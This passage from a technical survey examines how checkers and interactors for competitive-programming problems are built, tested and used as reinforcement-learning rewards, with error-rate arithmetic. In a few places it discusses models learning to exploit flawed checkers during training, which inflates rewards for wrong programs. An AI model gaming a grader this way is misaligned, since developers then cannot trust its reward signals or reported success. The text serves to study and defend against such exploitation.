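| Expects task numbers from 0 to 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Accepts everything | Accepts | Accepts |

Only the third checker fails the test, although the second and fourth are also wrong.

Wang and colleagues report, without counts, that the model's mistakes were mostly false rejections on multi-answer problems. The sample test can remove some of these, such as those from the third checker, but it leaves the text comparison in place, which is the fault that custom checkers are supposed to fix.

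### A second reading

In Klear-CodeTest, a model reviews the first draft of each checker. It gets the problem statement, the examples and the code, and looks for mishandled formats, missing requirements and crashes on invalid output. If it finds a problem, it writes a corrected program. The review prompt includes no results from running the checker, so the model has to find mistakes by reading the code. *CodeHacker* instead has a model write outputs designed to make the checker give wrong verdicts, and uses those wrong verdicts to repair it.

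Fu and colleagues tried the two stages on 700 problems from Open-R1 that need a special judge. They generated 100 tests for each problem and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of them:

| Stage | Valid checkers | Share of 700 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First draft | 334 | 47.7% |
| After review | 426 | 60.9% |

The number of problems with a valid checker rose by 92, from 334 to 426. The paper reports this as an improvement of 27.5%, which is the relative gain. The share of all problems with a valid checker rose by 13.1 percentage points, and 274 problems still had no valid checker.

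A checker that meets this standard can still ruin a reward. Suppose it works on 96 of 100 tests but rejects every correct output on the other four. If training uses 16 of the tests, chosen at random, a correct program has only a 49% chance of avoiding those four. If training uses all 100, no correct program passes.

Fu and colleagues don't define what it means for a checker to pass a test. If it means accepting a correct solution's output, a checker that accepts everything would pass every test. They say that stricter checks added in review reduced false acceptances, but under this definition such checks could never raise a checker's pass rate. The 92 extra checkers would then have to come from other repairs, such as looser tolerances, and would not be evidence that false acceptances fell.

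### Choosing the best of three

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has the model write 40 test cases for the checker. Each contains a valid input, an output that looks reasonable but may be wrong, the reference solution's output and the expected verdict. The model then writes three checkers, and the system keeps the one whose verdicts match the expected ones most often.

This works well against random mistakes. If each of the three checkers independently has a 20% chance of a serious bug, all three have one on only 0.8% of problems. On the other problems, the 40 cases still have to expose any bugs so that a sound checker is chosen.

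This method doesn't work if the model misreads the problem statement, because the test cases and the checkers may share the mistake. The equal-parity problem, for example, requires positive numbers. If the model takes "positive" to include zero, it would label `0 4 6` as correct for n = 10 and k = 3. If four of the 40 cases contain this mistake and only one of the three checkers rejects zero, that checker scores 36 while the other two may score 40, which leads the system to discard the only correct checker.

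The reference solution's outputs can expose a checker that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient. If the model thought that all the numbers had to be even, its checker would reject a reference output of `1 1 7` for n = 9. But a correct program never prints a zero, so its outputs can't reveal that the checker allows one.

*CodeContests-O* faces a similar risk. Its model writes the checker and the test generator in the same process and revises both as the tests become harder. This helps the checker handle unusual inputs, but a misunderstanding of the problem can affect both programs.

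Zhou and colleagues' full system wrongly rejected 1.2% of correct submissions to 720 recent Codeforces problems. When they removed the selection tests for input validators and checkers, the rate was 1.3% to 1.4%. The margin of error on the 1.2% is 0.3 points, so the difference could be chance.

The effect on multi-answer problems could be larger than the average effect, because the average includes many problems that need no special checker. If 30% of the problems need one, an overall rise of 0.2 points would mean a rise of about 0.7 points on those problems. Zhou and colleagues also say that selection mainly helps weaker models, and they ran this experiment with GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting.

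### Tests that favour lenient checkers

The Open-R1 team had DeepSeek-R1 write 20 to 100 checkers for each problem that seemed to need one, then tried them until one accepted the outputs of correct human solutions. These outputs test for false rejection much better than a single sample output does, because different people's solutions often print different valid outputs.

But a checker that accepts everything also passes. The builders had incorrect submissions, which they used to find difficult tests, but they describe no test of the checkers on wrong outputs. How much this matters depends on what the model tends to write. Here are invented shares for two problems:

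| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct checkers | 60% | 10% |
| Too strict | 35% | 70% |
| Too lenient | 5% | 20% |
| Lenient share of those that pass the test | 8% | 67% |

The test removes the strict checkers and leaves the lenient ones. Writing 100 checkers instead of 20 raises the chance that at least one will pass, but not the chance that a passing checker is correct.

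HardTests has a similar bias. It runs up to eight correct human programs on the generated inputs, uses the custom checker to compare their outputs, and requires two programs to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. An overly strict checker makes correct programs seem to disagree, so the problem may drop out of the dataset, but a lenient checker goes unnoticed because the programs still agree.

ScaleBox requires a new checker to accept the output of a known-correct solution and reject an empty or known-wrong output. If the checker fails either test, the system discards it and the model writes another. The empty output is a weak test because the template already contains a condition for that case, so a checker can pass it without any sound logic of its own. Known-wrong outputs are more informative, but Zheng and colleagues don't say how many they used or how they obtained them.

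The 27 hard problems on which they measured the results come from AetherCode, a benchmark of contest problems. Four models wrote up to 20 checkers for each problem, and the researchers ran the valid ones on 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions:

| Model that wrote the checkers | TPR | TNR |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% |
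| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% |

All four sets of checkers accepted wrong submissions more often than they rejected correct ones, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues observed. This may be because ScaleBox's testing removes checkers that reject a known-correct solution.

The differences between models are less certain than they look. Each problem has only about ten incorrect submissions, so if one problem's checkers accepted everything, that would lower TNR by about as much as the 4.3-point gap between the best and worst models.

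A TNR of 88.5% may also be too low for training on problems that a model rarely solves. If the model writes 1,000 programs and 100 are correct, a checker with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates accepts about 96 correct programs and 104 incorrect ones. Zheng and colleagues chose these 27 problems because their outputs are hard to verify, so the rates should be better on ordinary multi-answer problems.

### When exact match can go first

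ScaleBox accepts any output identical to the jury answer and runs the checker only on the rest. This saves time and keeps an overly strict checker from rejecting some correct programs.

The shortcut is safe if the jury answer is correct and the comparison ignores only differences that don't matter. It can go wrong in three ways:

| Situation | With the shortcut | With a complete checker |
|---|---|---|
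| The jury's path is invalid, and the program prints the same path | Accepts | Fail |
| The answer file is empty because the checker needs only the input, and the program prints nothing | Accepts | Rejects |
| The program must write 1,000,000,000 as a sum of two even numbers, the jury has `500000000 500000000`, and the program prints `500000000 500000002` | Accepts if the comparison applies a decimal tolerance to whole numbers | Rejects |

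The third case is a risk in ScaleBox, whose first comparison allows small differences between decimals. A tolerance should apply only to problems that specify one. Even then, a small change to a number in a witness may break an exact condition that the checker would have tested.

Developers also have to turn off the exact-match shortcut when they test a checker. Otherwise, a checker that rejects everything could seem to accept the reference solution, because the shortcut would accept the output before the checker ran.

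### Why the results can't be ranked

The published figures measure different things:

| System | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Klear-CodeTest | Checkers that pass more than 95% of 100 tests, for 700 problems | 60.9% valid |
| ScaleBox | Checkers' verdicts on 529 submissions to 27 problems | TPR 90.0–96.3%, TNR 84.2–88.5% |
| AutoCode | Complete test suites' verdicts on submissions to 720 problems | 98.7% agree with the official verdict |
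| HardTests | Complete test suites' verdicts on human submissions to 800 problems | TPR 93.0% |
| CodeContests+ and Open-R1 | No separate measurement of checkers | None |

Klear-CodeTest counts a checker as a failure if it passes only 95 of its 100 tests, while ScaleBox gives credit for each correct verdict. The same set of checkers could therefore score poorly on Klear-CodeTest's measure and well on ScaleBox's.

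The figures for AutoCode and HardTests also cover problems that need no special checker and include errors caused by weak tests. If 30% of AutoCode's 720 problems needed a special checker and all its errors were on those problems, it would have misjudged about 4% of the submissions to them. That seems better than ScaleBox, but ScaleBox was tested on problems chosen because they were hard to check, and AutoCode was not.

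Even the same measure can give very different results for the same dataset. Zhou and colleagues tested several existing datasets on 7,538 problems, with 26 human submissions for each. These are the shares of correct submissions that two of the datasets accepted, compared with earlier or separate measurements:

| Dataset | Other measurement | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| HardTests | 93.0%, from He and colleagues | 74.2% |
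| CodeContests+ | About 96%, from *CodeHacker* | 68.4% |

These gaps of 19 and 28 points must come largely from the choice of problems and submissions, the labels or the way the researchers ran the programs. The gaps are much larger than the differences between the four models in ScaleBox.

AutoCode agreed with the official verdicts 91.1% of the time on the 7,538 problems and 98.7% of the time on the 720 recent ones, even though Zhou and colleagues consider the recent problems harder. They used o3 for the larger set and GPT-5 for the smaller one, and the submissions for one set came from people while those for the other came from language models. A fair ranking would require each system to use the same model to write checkers for the same problems and judge the same outputs.

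## How can a checker be tested before it supplies rewards?

A developer can test a checker by running it on outputs whose correct verdicts are known. Each test, or probe, consists of an input, an output, the jury answer and the correct verdict. Published systems differ greatly in how many probes they use. Wang and colleagues try only the sample output, while Zhou and colleagues use 40 probes per problem.

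### Correct, wrong and malformed outputs

A test plan needs correct outputs to reveal false rejections and plausible wrong outputs to reveal false acceptances. It also needs malformed outputs, which show whether the checker can handle bad data without crashing. This is a small plan for the equal-parity problem, in which a program writes n as a sum of k positive integers that are all even or all odd, or prints NO:

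| Kind | n and k | Output | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 and 3 | `YES 2 2 6` | Comparing the text with the jury's `YES 4 2 4` |
| Correct | 9 and 3 | `YES 3 3 3` | Insisting on even numbers |
| Correct | 10 and 3 | `yes 4 4 2` | Insisting on capitals |
| Correct | 3 and 2 | `NO` | Rejecting every NO |
| Wrong | 10 and 3 | `YES 0 4 6` | Allowing zero |
| Wrong | 3 and 2 | `YES 1 2` | Ignoring the parity rule |
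| Wrong | 10 and 3 | `NO` | Accepting NO without verifying it |
| Malformed | 10 and 3 | An empty file | Treating missing output as valid |
| Malformed | 10 and 3 | `YES 4 2 x` | Crashing on text where a number should be |
| Malformed | 10 and 3 | `YES` and ten million numbers | Running out of time or memory |

Each wrong output used to test a checker should break only one rule. The output `YES 5 2 4` breaks two, because it mixes odd and even numbers and its numbers add up to 11 instead of 10. A checker that never tests parity would still reject it because of the sum, so this test would not reveal the missing parity check.

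If a checker relies on the jury answer, some probes should include an incorrect jury answer. For the heaviest-path problem, a developer could supply a jury path of weight 6 and an output path of weight 8. The checker should return Fail, and the developer can see whether the training system handles that verdict as intended.

### Correct outputs that differ from each other

Programs that a contest site has accepted are a convenient source of correct outputs, but many of them print the same thing, so the number of different outputs matters much more than the number of programs. In the four-task ordering problem, for example, the jury answer is `1 2 3 4`. A faulty checker that only compares text would accept a hundred programs that use a queue, because they all print the jury's order. It would reject the correct output `2 4 1 3` from a single program that uses a stack, which would expose the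 fault.

The best inputs for testing a checker are valid ones on which accepted programs give different outputs. Dataset builders who keep only the tests on which reference solutions give the same output discard these inputs.

A developer can also make new correct outputs from old ones. Swapping two neighbouring tasks in a valid order gives another valid order, unless a rule requires the first to come before the second. Repeating these swaps from `1 2 3 4` produces all five valid orders.

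An accepted program can still print a wrong output on a new input. *Beyond the Verdict* gives an example from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), in which a program must print an array that meets several conditions, or −1 if no such array exists. One program passed all the official tests although it used 0 to mean "no condition here". On a 14-byte input with a condition that the minimum be 0, the program ignored the condition and printed −1, although the array `0` was a correct answer. If a developer had assumed that −1 was correct and used it to test a good checker, the checker would have rejected it and seemed too strict. When a checker rejects a supposedly correct output, someone should verify the output before changing the checker.

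### Attacking the checker

*CodeHacker* has a language model search for probes that a particular checker gets wrong:

1. The model reads the problem statement and the checker's code, looking for missing tests and overly rigid comparisons.
2. It writes an input with two outputs. In the deception attack, the output is wrong but looks valid, and the model hopes the checker will accept it. In the rejection attack, the output is correct but unusual, often a valid alternative to the jury's answer, and the model hopes the checker will reject it.
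3. The system runs the checker on both outputs. If either attack succeeds, the model rewrites the checker using the failed case, and the attacks start again.
4. The process stops after a set number of unsuccessful rounds in a row.

One of the repaired checkers was for Codeforces problem 25B, in which a program splits a phone number into groups of two or three digits with hyphens between them. For 12345, both `12-345` and `123-45` are correct. The old checker deletes all spaces before it examines the line, and its code for splitting the line overlooks a hyphen at the end. The repaired checker examines every character:

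| Output for 12345 | Old checker | Repaired checker |
|---|---|---|
| `123-45` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `1234-5` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `1 2-345` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `12-345-` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `12-345` with a space after it | Accepts | Rejects |

The repair stopped the checker from accepting `1 2-345` and `12-345-`, but it also made the checker reject a trailing space, which many judges allow. If this problem's official judge allows it too, the repair replaced two false acceptances with a false rejection. Developers should rerun the probes that should be accepted after every repair, even one that only makes the checker stricter.

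An attack with a wrong label can make the checker worse. For example, if the model labels an invalid output as correct, the "repair" will make the checker accept it. *CodeHacker* guards against this in three ways. It uses very small inputs, so the right answer is easy to work out. It requires the model to derive the correct output step by step. A separate model then checks the input, reasoning and output against the problem's rules, and the system updates the checker only if that model approves.

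These guards can fail if both models misread the problem statement in the same way. Small inputs also miss some faults, such as a 32-bit total that overflows only when the numbers are large. The researchers describe the guards as protection for outputs labelled correct, so a valid output that the model mislabels as wrong could make the checker too strict.

People stepped in when the model could not write a correct validator or checker, which happened in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on problems with a Codeforces difficulty rating above 2,000. For some of these problems, checking an output was itself a hard problem, such as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. People also reviewed every validator and checker that the process had changed, so the results show what models can do with human help.

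### Weak checkers or weak inputs?

The researchers measured the effect of each repair on 1,000 CodeContests+ problems that need a special judge:

| Tests | TPR | TNR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 95.34% | 82.18% |
| Repaired validators | 95.50% | 82.08% |
| Repaired validators and checkers | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| Repaired validators and checkers, plus harder inputs | 96.38% | 96.05% |

Repairing the checkers removed about a quarter of the false rejections, which fell from 4.5% to 3.4% of correct submissions. It had less effect on false acceptances, which fell from 17.9% to 16.0% of incorrect submissions. Adding harder inputs then reduced false acceptances to 4.0%. Most false acceptances therefore came from inputs that never triggered the programs' bugs, so the programs printed correct outputs that even a better checker would have accepted.

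In Codeforces problem 1388A, a program must write N as a sum of four different positive integers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. One submission prints 6, 10, 14 and N − 30 whenever N is above 30. This is correct except when N is 36, 40 or 44, because the last number then repeats one of the others. For N = 36 it prints `6 10 14 6`, although `6 10 15 5` would be correct. A test with 1,000 values of N chosen at random from 1 to 200,000 has only a 1.5% chance of including one of the three bad values. Catching this program requires both an input with a bad value and a checker that tests whether the numbers differ.

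The researchers built the harder inputs to break submissions that had wrongly passed the old tests, so the TNR of 96.05% may be too optimistic for new programs. They also repaired the checkers before adding the inputs. Harder inputs make programs print more wrong outputs, so weak checkers left unrepaired might have caused more false acceptances.

The small gain from better checkers also doesn't reliably predict how much they matter in training, because programs that exploit a flaw in the checker can become common once training rewards them, even if contestants rarely write such programs.

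The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on the original tests and on the strengthened ones, then gave it one attempt at each of 287 LiveCodeBench problems. Its scores work out to 122 problems solved before training, 126 after training on the original tests and 134 after the strengthened ones. The difference of eight problems could easily be due to chance, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checkers from that of the inputs.

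### Discarding graders that reject a correct program

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied graders that language models wrote for single functions. Each model read a function's description and wrote a test suite, which calls the function on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected values. The researchers ran the suites on programs that a stronger set of tests had labelled correct or wrong. The suites accepted only 4% to 44% of the correct programs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

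The researchers then discarded every suite that rejected a program known to be correct. This reduced false rejection from between 58% and 92% to about 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the suites remained.

The gate can't detect a suite that accepts every program. Only about eight of the 164 suites by Mistral-7B, the weakest of the models that wrote suites, passed the gate, and two of those accepted everything. A gate should therefore also include programs known to be wrong.

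The correct programs should also come from different authors. Suites by Qwen2.5-14B that had passed the gate had a false rejection rate of 1.0% on correct programs by two Qwen models, but 6.4% on correct programs by three other model families. The suites probably required incidental details of how Qwen models write code.

The low acceptance rates probably don't carry over to checkers, because the models mainly struggled to work out expected values, and a checker applies a rule instead of storing such values. Of 164 Qwen2.5-14B test suites examined more closely, 70% ran properly but rejected the reference solution because an expected value was wrong, and only 9% crashed.

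Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that models find it much easier to write a rule as code than to apply it themselves. The models were shown a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". When three Qwen models listed the words that fit, they scored between 0.26 and 0.48 on F1, which penalises both missing and wrongly included words and has a maximum of 1. When the same models wrote a short program to test each word, they scored at least 0.98. However, the prompt stated the rule in a few words. A contest statement may spread its rules over a page and leave some implicit, so writing a checker should be harder.

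The gate also works for checkers, but it needs several correct programs that print different outputs. A function in these benchmarks usually has one correct result for each input, so one reference program is a fairly good test. On a multi-answer problem, a checker that only compares text will pass the gate if the known-correct program also produced the jury answers.

Chen and colleagues rescued discarded test suites by replacing each wrong expected value with the reference program's result, which raised the usable share of Qwen2.5-14B's suites from 21% to 69%. This method does not carry over to problems with multiple valid outputs, because it would again require every output to match the reference program's exactly.

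The study by Chen and colleagues also gives a reason to run a checker instead of just having a model read it. The researchers planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked models to correct them. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters removed 71% and 86% of the planted wrong entries, but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. Reviewers of checkers may likewise notice an unnecessary test more easily than a missing one, which would make them more likely to overlook the faults that cause false acceptances. The researchers did not plant faults in checkers, so this remains a guess.

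### Six checkers written by people

For *Beyond the Verdict*, experienced contest programmers wrote the checkers for the six USACO problems that needed one. Each checker reconstructs what the program claims to have done. The table adds a wrong output that would be worth trying on each:

| What the checker verifies | A wrong output to try |
|---|---|
| The stated optimum is right, and the printed assignment of positions produces valid subsequences | The right optimum with an invalid assignment |
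| The printed keystrokes type the target string | Keystrokes that leave out the last letter |
| The printed order, and the labels for truth-tellers and liars, fit every claim | An order that lists one item twice |
| The swaps produce the right string and stay within the limit | The right string, reached with one swap too many |
| The number of attacks is the minimum, and the attacks reduce every target's health to zero | The right number of attacks, with one target still alive |
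| The array satisfies every query, or no such array exists | A claim that no array exists when one does |

Several of these outputs are nearly right, so they test whether the checker looks beyond a correct number or string.

The researchers tested each checker on the judging system that would use it. They also rejudged all 900 programs in the benchmark and kept only those whose scores stayed the same. But the original scores came from the same system, so rejudging mainly shows that the verdicts are repeatable, and a checker that made the same mistake both times would pass. The researchers report no error rates for the six checkers.

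### How many accepted programs are correct?

If a share p of the model's programs are correct, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

The best pair of rates in the ScaleBox study was a TPR of 96.3% and a TNR of 88.5%. The table shows what these rates would mean in training, and what would change if the TNR were 99%:

| Share of all programs that are correct | Share of accepted programs that are correct, TNR 88.5% | The same, TNR 99% |
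|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 20% | 68% | 96% |
| 5% | 31% | 84% |
| 1% | 8% | 49% |

When 5% of programs are correct, more than two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong programs. Even if the checker accepted every correct program (a TPR of 100%), the share of rewards going to correct programs would stay at about 31%. For 90% of the accepted programs to be correct, the checker would have to reject about 99.4% of wrong programs (its TNR). On hard problems, where few programs are correct, developers should therefore put most of their effort into finding wrong outputs that the checker accepts.

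These shares change during training. As the model gets better at a problem, p rises and a larger share of the rewards goes to correct programs. But if the model learns to exploit the checker, its wrong programs pass more often and the TNR falls. A TNR measured before training may then be higher than the actual TNR later in training.

### What 30 clean probes can show

Suppose a developer takes 30 wrong outputs at random from those a model prints, and the checker rejects all of them. If the checker wrongly accepts a share e of such outputs, the chance of this clean result is (1 − e)³⁰:

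| True false-acceptance rate | Chance that all 30 probes are clean |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |

With 95% confidence, the clean result rules out only false-acceptance rates above 9.5%, so a rate of 1% is still quite possible. If each wrong program prints one wrong output, the TNR could be as low as 90.5%. At that TNR, if 5% of programs are correct, only about 35% of the accepted ones would be correct. Showing that the TNR is at least 99.4% would take about 500 clean probes.

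Likewise, a checker that accepts 30 out of 30 correct outputs could still have a 9.5% chance of rejecting a correct output. If such rejections were independent, a correct program would pass 20 tests only 14% of the time. If the 30 probes are split evenly among correct, wrong and malformed outputs, clean results rule out only error rates above 26% for each type.

This calculation applies to random outputs, but most probes in a test plan are deliberate. A deliberate probe doesn't provide an estimate of the error rate, but it can show whether the checker has a particular fault. For example, the output `YES 5 2 3` shows whether an equal-parity checker tests parity at all. Random outputs might take a long time to reveal the same fault if the model rarely mixes odd and even numbers. Thirty deliberate probes therefore reveal much more if each breaks a different rule than if they all break the same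 one.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the developer has already used the probes to repair the checker. After enough repairs, any checker will pass them, including one fixed only for those 30 cases. Estimating the remaining error rate requires probes that neither the developer nor the model has used.

Testing one random wrong output for each of 1,000 problems would give a good estimate of how often a dataset's checkers accept wrong outputs on average. But it would provide almost no information about any one checker, and a model can exploit a single bad checker even if the average rate is very low.

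## How are interactive problems graded?

A checker examines a program's output after the program has stopped. In an interactive problem, part of the input is hidden and the program must obtain it through queries, so the interactor that answers them must run at the same time as the program.

### Two programs joined by pipes

Suppose a submission must find a hidden whole number from 1 to 8. It can make up to three queries, each checking whether the number is above some value, and then it must give its answer. The judge starts the submission and the interactor as separate processes and connects them with two pipes, each carrying one program's output to the other's input. The submission prints `? 4` to check whether the number is above 4, and the interactor prints `YES` or `NO`. The submission prints `! 7` to give 7 as its final answer. The hidden number is in a file that only the interactor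 can read.

Most programs collect their output in a buffer in memory and send it in large blocks to save time. An interactive program has to flush the buffer (send its contents immediately) after every message. Otherwise the message may stay in the buffer while the program waits for a reply.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, a benchmark of 322 interactive problems, define the exchange formally. Let S be the submission, J the interactor and x the hidden test case. The transcript τ is the list of queries and replies so far. In round t, the query q, the reply r and the new transcript are

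qₜ = S(τₜ₋₁)

rₜ = J(x, τₜ₋₁, qₜ)

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ followed by (qₜ, rₜ)

The submission's next query can depend only on the transcript, while the interactor's reply can also depend on the hidden data. After the last round, the submission works out its answer a from the full transcript τ. The protocol Π sets the format of the messages and says when the exchange ends. The budget B limits Q(τ), which usually counts the queries. The verdict is Accepted if and only if

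τ follows Π, Q(τ) ≤ B, and a is correct for x.

Exact matching can't grade the exchange between a submission and the interactor, because two correct submissions may send different queries and get different replies. With testlib, the interactor can give the verdict itself or write a log for an ordinary checker to grade afterwards.

### Deadlock, protocol violation and budget overrun

Here is how the guessing game should treat some faulty programs:

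| What the program does | Result |
|---|---|
| Prints `? 4` without flushing, then waits | Deadlock |
| Prints `? four` | Protocol violation |
| Stops without giving an answer | Protocol violation |
| Asks a fourth question | Budget overrun |
| Follows every rule but gives the wrong number | Wrong answer |

In a deadlock, each program waits for the other. Li and colleagues describe a deadlock in a program that GPT-5.2 wrote for a problem with several cases per test. The program printed the answer to one case without flushing the output, then tried to read the next case. The interactor was still waiting for the answer, so it never sent the next case. Waiting uses almost no processor time, so a limit on processor time would never have stopped this program, and the judge also needs a limit on elapsed time. During training, each deadlocked program occupies a machine until it reaches that limit.

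A protocol violation is a message that is not allowed at that point in the exchange. In one problem, a program measures distances between stars, prints the word `answer`, and then lists all the distances. With two stars, Gemini 2.5 Pro's program printed `answer` before measuring the distance, so the interactor received the word `measure` where a number was required.

A program can exceed the query limit even if every message it sends is valid. DeepSeek-V3.2 tried every possible route through a game with 20 left-or-right choices, which took 1,048,576 queries when the limit was 300,000. If one test contains several cases, the interactor may also need to count the queries for each case separately. In the guessing game, a program that asked five questions in one round and one in the next would stay within a total of six but break the limit of three per round.

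Contests may report all of these as wrong answers, and a binary reward treats them the same way. The separate labels help developers find the cause, but they can mislead. One program made 2,868 queries and then deadlocked. Li and colleagues suggest that the interactor had sent a single −1, which signals an invalid query or an exhausted budget, while the program was waiting for two numbers. If so, the program deadlocked because it had already made an invalid query or exhausted its budget.

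An interactor's crash is also harder to interpret than a checker's. In one problem, the interactor prints `Correct` after each right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's program read that word as the start of the next case and exited. The interactor then crashed when it wrote to the closed pipe. The submission was at fault, although the crash could look like the setters' error.

Anyone who reuses the InteractBench interactors for training also needs the separate program that compares the query count with the limit. The prompt for writing the interactors includes instructions to count queries but not to reject a program for exceeding the limit, so a training system that used only the interactor's verdict could reward programs that make too many queries.

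### A fixed number or a moving one

A fixed interactor chooses the hidden number before the first query, while an adaptive interactor determines it through its replies as the exchange proceeds. The difference matters most for programs that sometimes succeed by luck.

Three yes-or-no replies have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, just enough to tell eight numbers apart, so the program must halve the remaining numbers with each question. Suppose it first asks whether the number is above 2. If the reply is no, only 1 and 2 are left, and one more question identifies the number. If the reply is yes, six numbers are left, but two more replies have only four combinations, too few to tell them apart.

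Such a program can still find six of the eight numbers. Suppose it next asks about 5, then about 3 or 6, and guesses the smaller number when two are left. It fails only if the hidden number is 5 or 8. With a fixed interactor and a random hidden number in each test, it passes one test 75% of the time, all of three tests 42% of the time, and all of ten about 6%.

An adaptive interactor can catch it in a single test:

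```
left = {1, 2, ..., 8}
used = 0
repeat:
    read the next message
    if it is "! a" with a from 1 to 8:
        if a is the only number in left: ACCEPTED
        otherwise: WRONG ANSWER
    if it is not "? m" with m from 1 to 8: PROTOCOL VIOLATION
    used = used + 1
    if used > 3: BUDGET OVERRUN
    high = the numbers in left that are above m
    low = the other numbers in left
    if high has at least as many numbers as low:
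        reply YES and set left = high
    otherwise:
        reply NO and set left = low
    flush the reply
```

The interactor stores no hidden number, only the list of numbers that fit all its replies so far. Each reply keeps the larger part of that list. Against both programs below, it happens to reply YES every time:

| Step | Balanced program | Numbers left | Unbalanced program | Numbers left |
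|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query | Above 4? | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Above 2? | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Second query | Above 6? | 7, 8 | Above 5? | 6, 7, 8 |
| Third query | Above 7? | 8 | Above 6? | 7, 8 |
| Answer | 8, accepted | | 7, rejected | |

The interactor rejects the unbalanced program's answer of 7 because 8 also fits every reply, so the hidden number could still be 8. If the interactor accepted any number that fit the replies, the program would pass by guessing. It could even pass without making any queries, because all eight numbers fit at the start.

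Keeping the larger set is the hardest reply in this game, but not in every problem. If queries have more than two possible replies, one query might distinguish all four candidates in one set, while another set of three needs two queries. The interactor should then keep the set of three, because keeping the four would make the test too easy and might let a flawed strategy pass.

### A lost reply

Codeforces problem 2096G is an example of adaptive grading. The program must find a hidden number from 1 to n, and must print all its queries before it gets any replies. Each query is a list of numbers. The reply is L if the hidden number is in the first half of the list, R if it is in the second half, and N if it is not in the list. One reply goes missing, and the interactor may choose which one after it receives all the queries.

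For n = 9, the program must use exactly three queries. If the nine numbers are arranged in a grid with three rows and three columns, one query can identify the row and another the column. A flawed program might use its third query to identify the row again. A fixed interactor that always drops the first reply would accept this program, because the third reply repeats the missing information. The adaptive interactor checks all three possible losses. Dropping the column reply leaves three candidates, so it drops that reply and rejects the program.

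A correct program can ask for the sum of the row and column numbers, modulo 3, in its third query. Any two of the replies then determine the third. The InteractBench interactor for this problem accepts an answer only if at most one candidate remains, whichever reply is missing. It breaks ties by a fixed rule, so the same program always gets the same verdict.

### When may an interactor adapt?

Li and colleagues use an adaptive interactor, whose replies can depend on earlier queries, only when the problem statement allows it, as in problem 2096G. Many other statements guarantee that the hidden data will not change.

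Breaking that promise does not make a correct program fail, as long as the program makes no random choices and the replies stay consistent. Consistency means that at least one hidden value fits every reply. If the interactor had fixed that value from the start, the program would have asked the same questions and received the same replies, so a program that is correct for every fixed value still passes.

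An adaptive interactor can, however, wrongly reject a program that makes random choices. Suppose 500 of 1,000 boxes contain a prize, and a program must find one by opening at most 20. If the contents are fixed, a program that opens boxes at random has less than a one in a million chance of finding 20 empty ones in a row. But an adaptive interactor can report that all 20 are empty, since the prizes could be in the other 980. Rejecting the program is then a mistake if the problem statement guaranteed fixed contents.

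A fixed interactor can still reject lucky guesses if the problem statement allows it. In a problem from the 2025 ICPC Rocky Mountain regional contest, a program compares applicants in pairs to find the strongest few. The applicants' order never changes, but even a correct set counts as a wrong answer unless the program's comparisons rule out every other possible set.

If adaptive replies contradict each other, the interactor may reject a correct program. Suppose it replies that the number is above 4, then that it is not above 5, and then, when the program queries 4 again, that it is not above 4. No number fits all three replies. A correct program may crash, loop forever or print 5, and the interactor may reject it in every case. In the guessing game, the interactor can prevent this by listing the remaining numbers and always giving the reply that keeps the larger part of the list, since the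 larger part of a nonempty list is never empty. When the hidden object is a large network, there may be far too many candidates to list, and showing that even one still fits can be a hard problem.

A developer can test an adaptive interactor for contradictory replies by having it name one remaining candidate at the end. A fixed interactor that holds this candidate then answers the same queries, and its replies should match the adaptive interactor's. This test covers only the exchanges the developer runs, so it should include programs that make unusual queries.

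### Choosing an interactor with broken programs

Language models can write both checkers and interactors. AutoCode's method for checkers uses inputs and outputs with expected verdicts, but an interactor must be run with whole programs. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the model create "mutants" by making small changes to the reference solution, such as replacing < with ≤ or removing a test. One mutant, for a problem about reconstructing a hidden tree, compares a point's number with a group's label instead of comparing two labels, but still works on the sample.

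The model writes three candidate interactors, and the system runs each one with the reference solution and all the mutants. It prefers a candidate that accepts the reference, then the one that rejects the most mutants. Here are invented results with ten mutants:

| Candidate | Accepts the reference | Mutants rejected |
|---|---|---:|
| A | Yes | 9 |
| B | Yes | 8 |
| C | No | 10 |

The system chooses A. That choice is right if all ten mutants are wrong, but a small change sometimes leaves a program correct. If two of the ten still work, a perfect interactor would reject only eight, so A is too strict. The developer can reduce this risk by first running the mutants on the official judge, if the site allows it.

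A single reference solution is also a weak test for false rejection. For example, an interactor might reject the valid query `? 5 2` because it requires the smaller number first. A reference solution that always uses that order never exposes the fault. The published algorithm returns the best of the three candidates even if none accepts the reference solution, so a developer should add a rule that discards the problem in that case.

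How well this method works on interactive problems alone is unknown. AutoCode's 98.7% agreement with official verdicts covers problems of all kinds, and its larger test set contains no interactive ones.

### Forty-five programs for every problem

InteractBench uses more programs to test each interactor. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview draft test generators, and GPT-5.2 selects one to produce 100 tests for the problem. The two models then draft interactors. A candidate interactor must agree with the official verdict on 15 accepted and 15 rejected human submissions and reject 15 mutant programs. Some mutants follow the protocol but give wrong answers, while others narrowly break a rule, for example by making one query too many.

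If a candidate fails, the models get a record of the exchange and try again, up to three times. If those attempts also fail, experienced contest programmers take over, which happened for 31 of the 322 problems.

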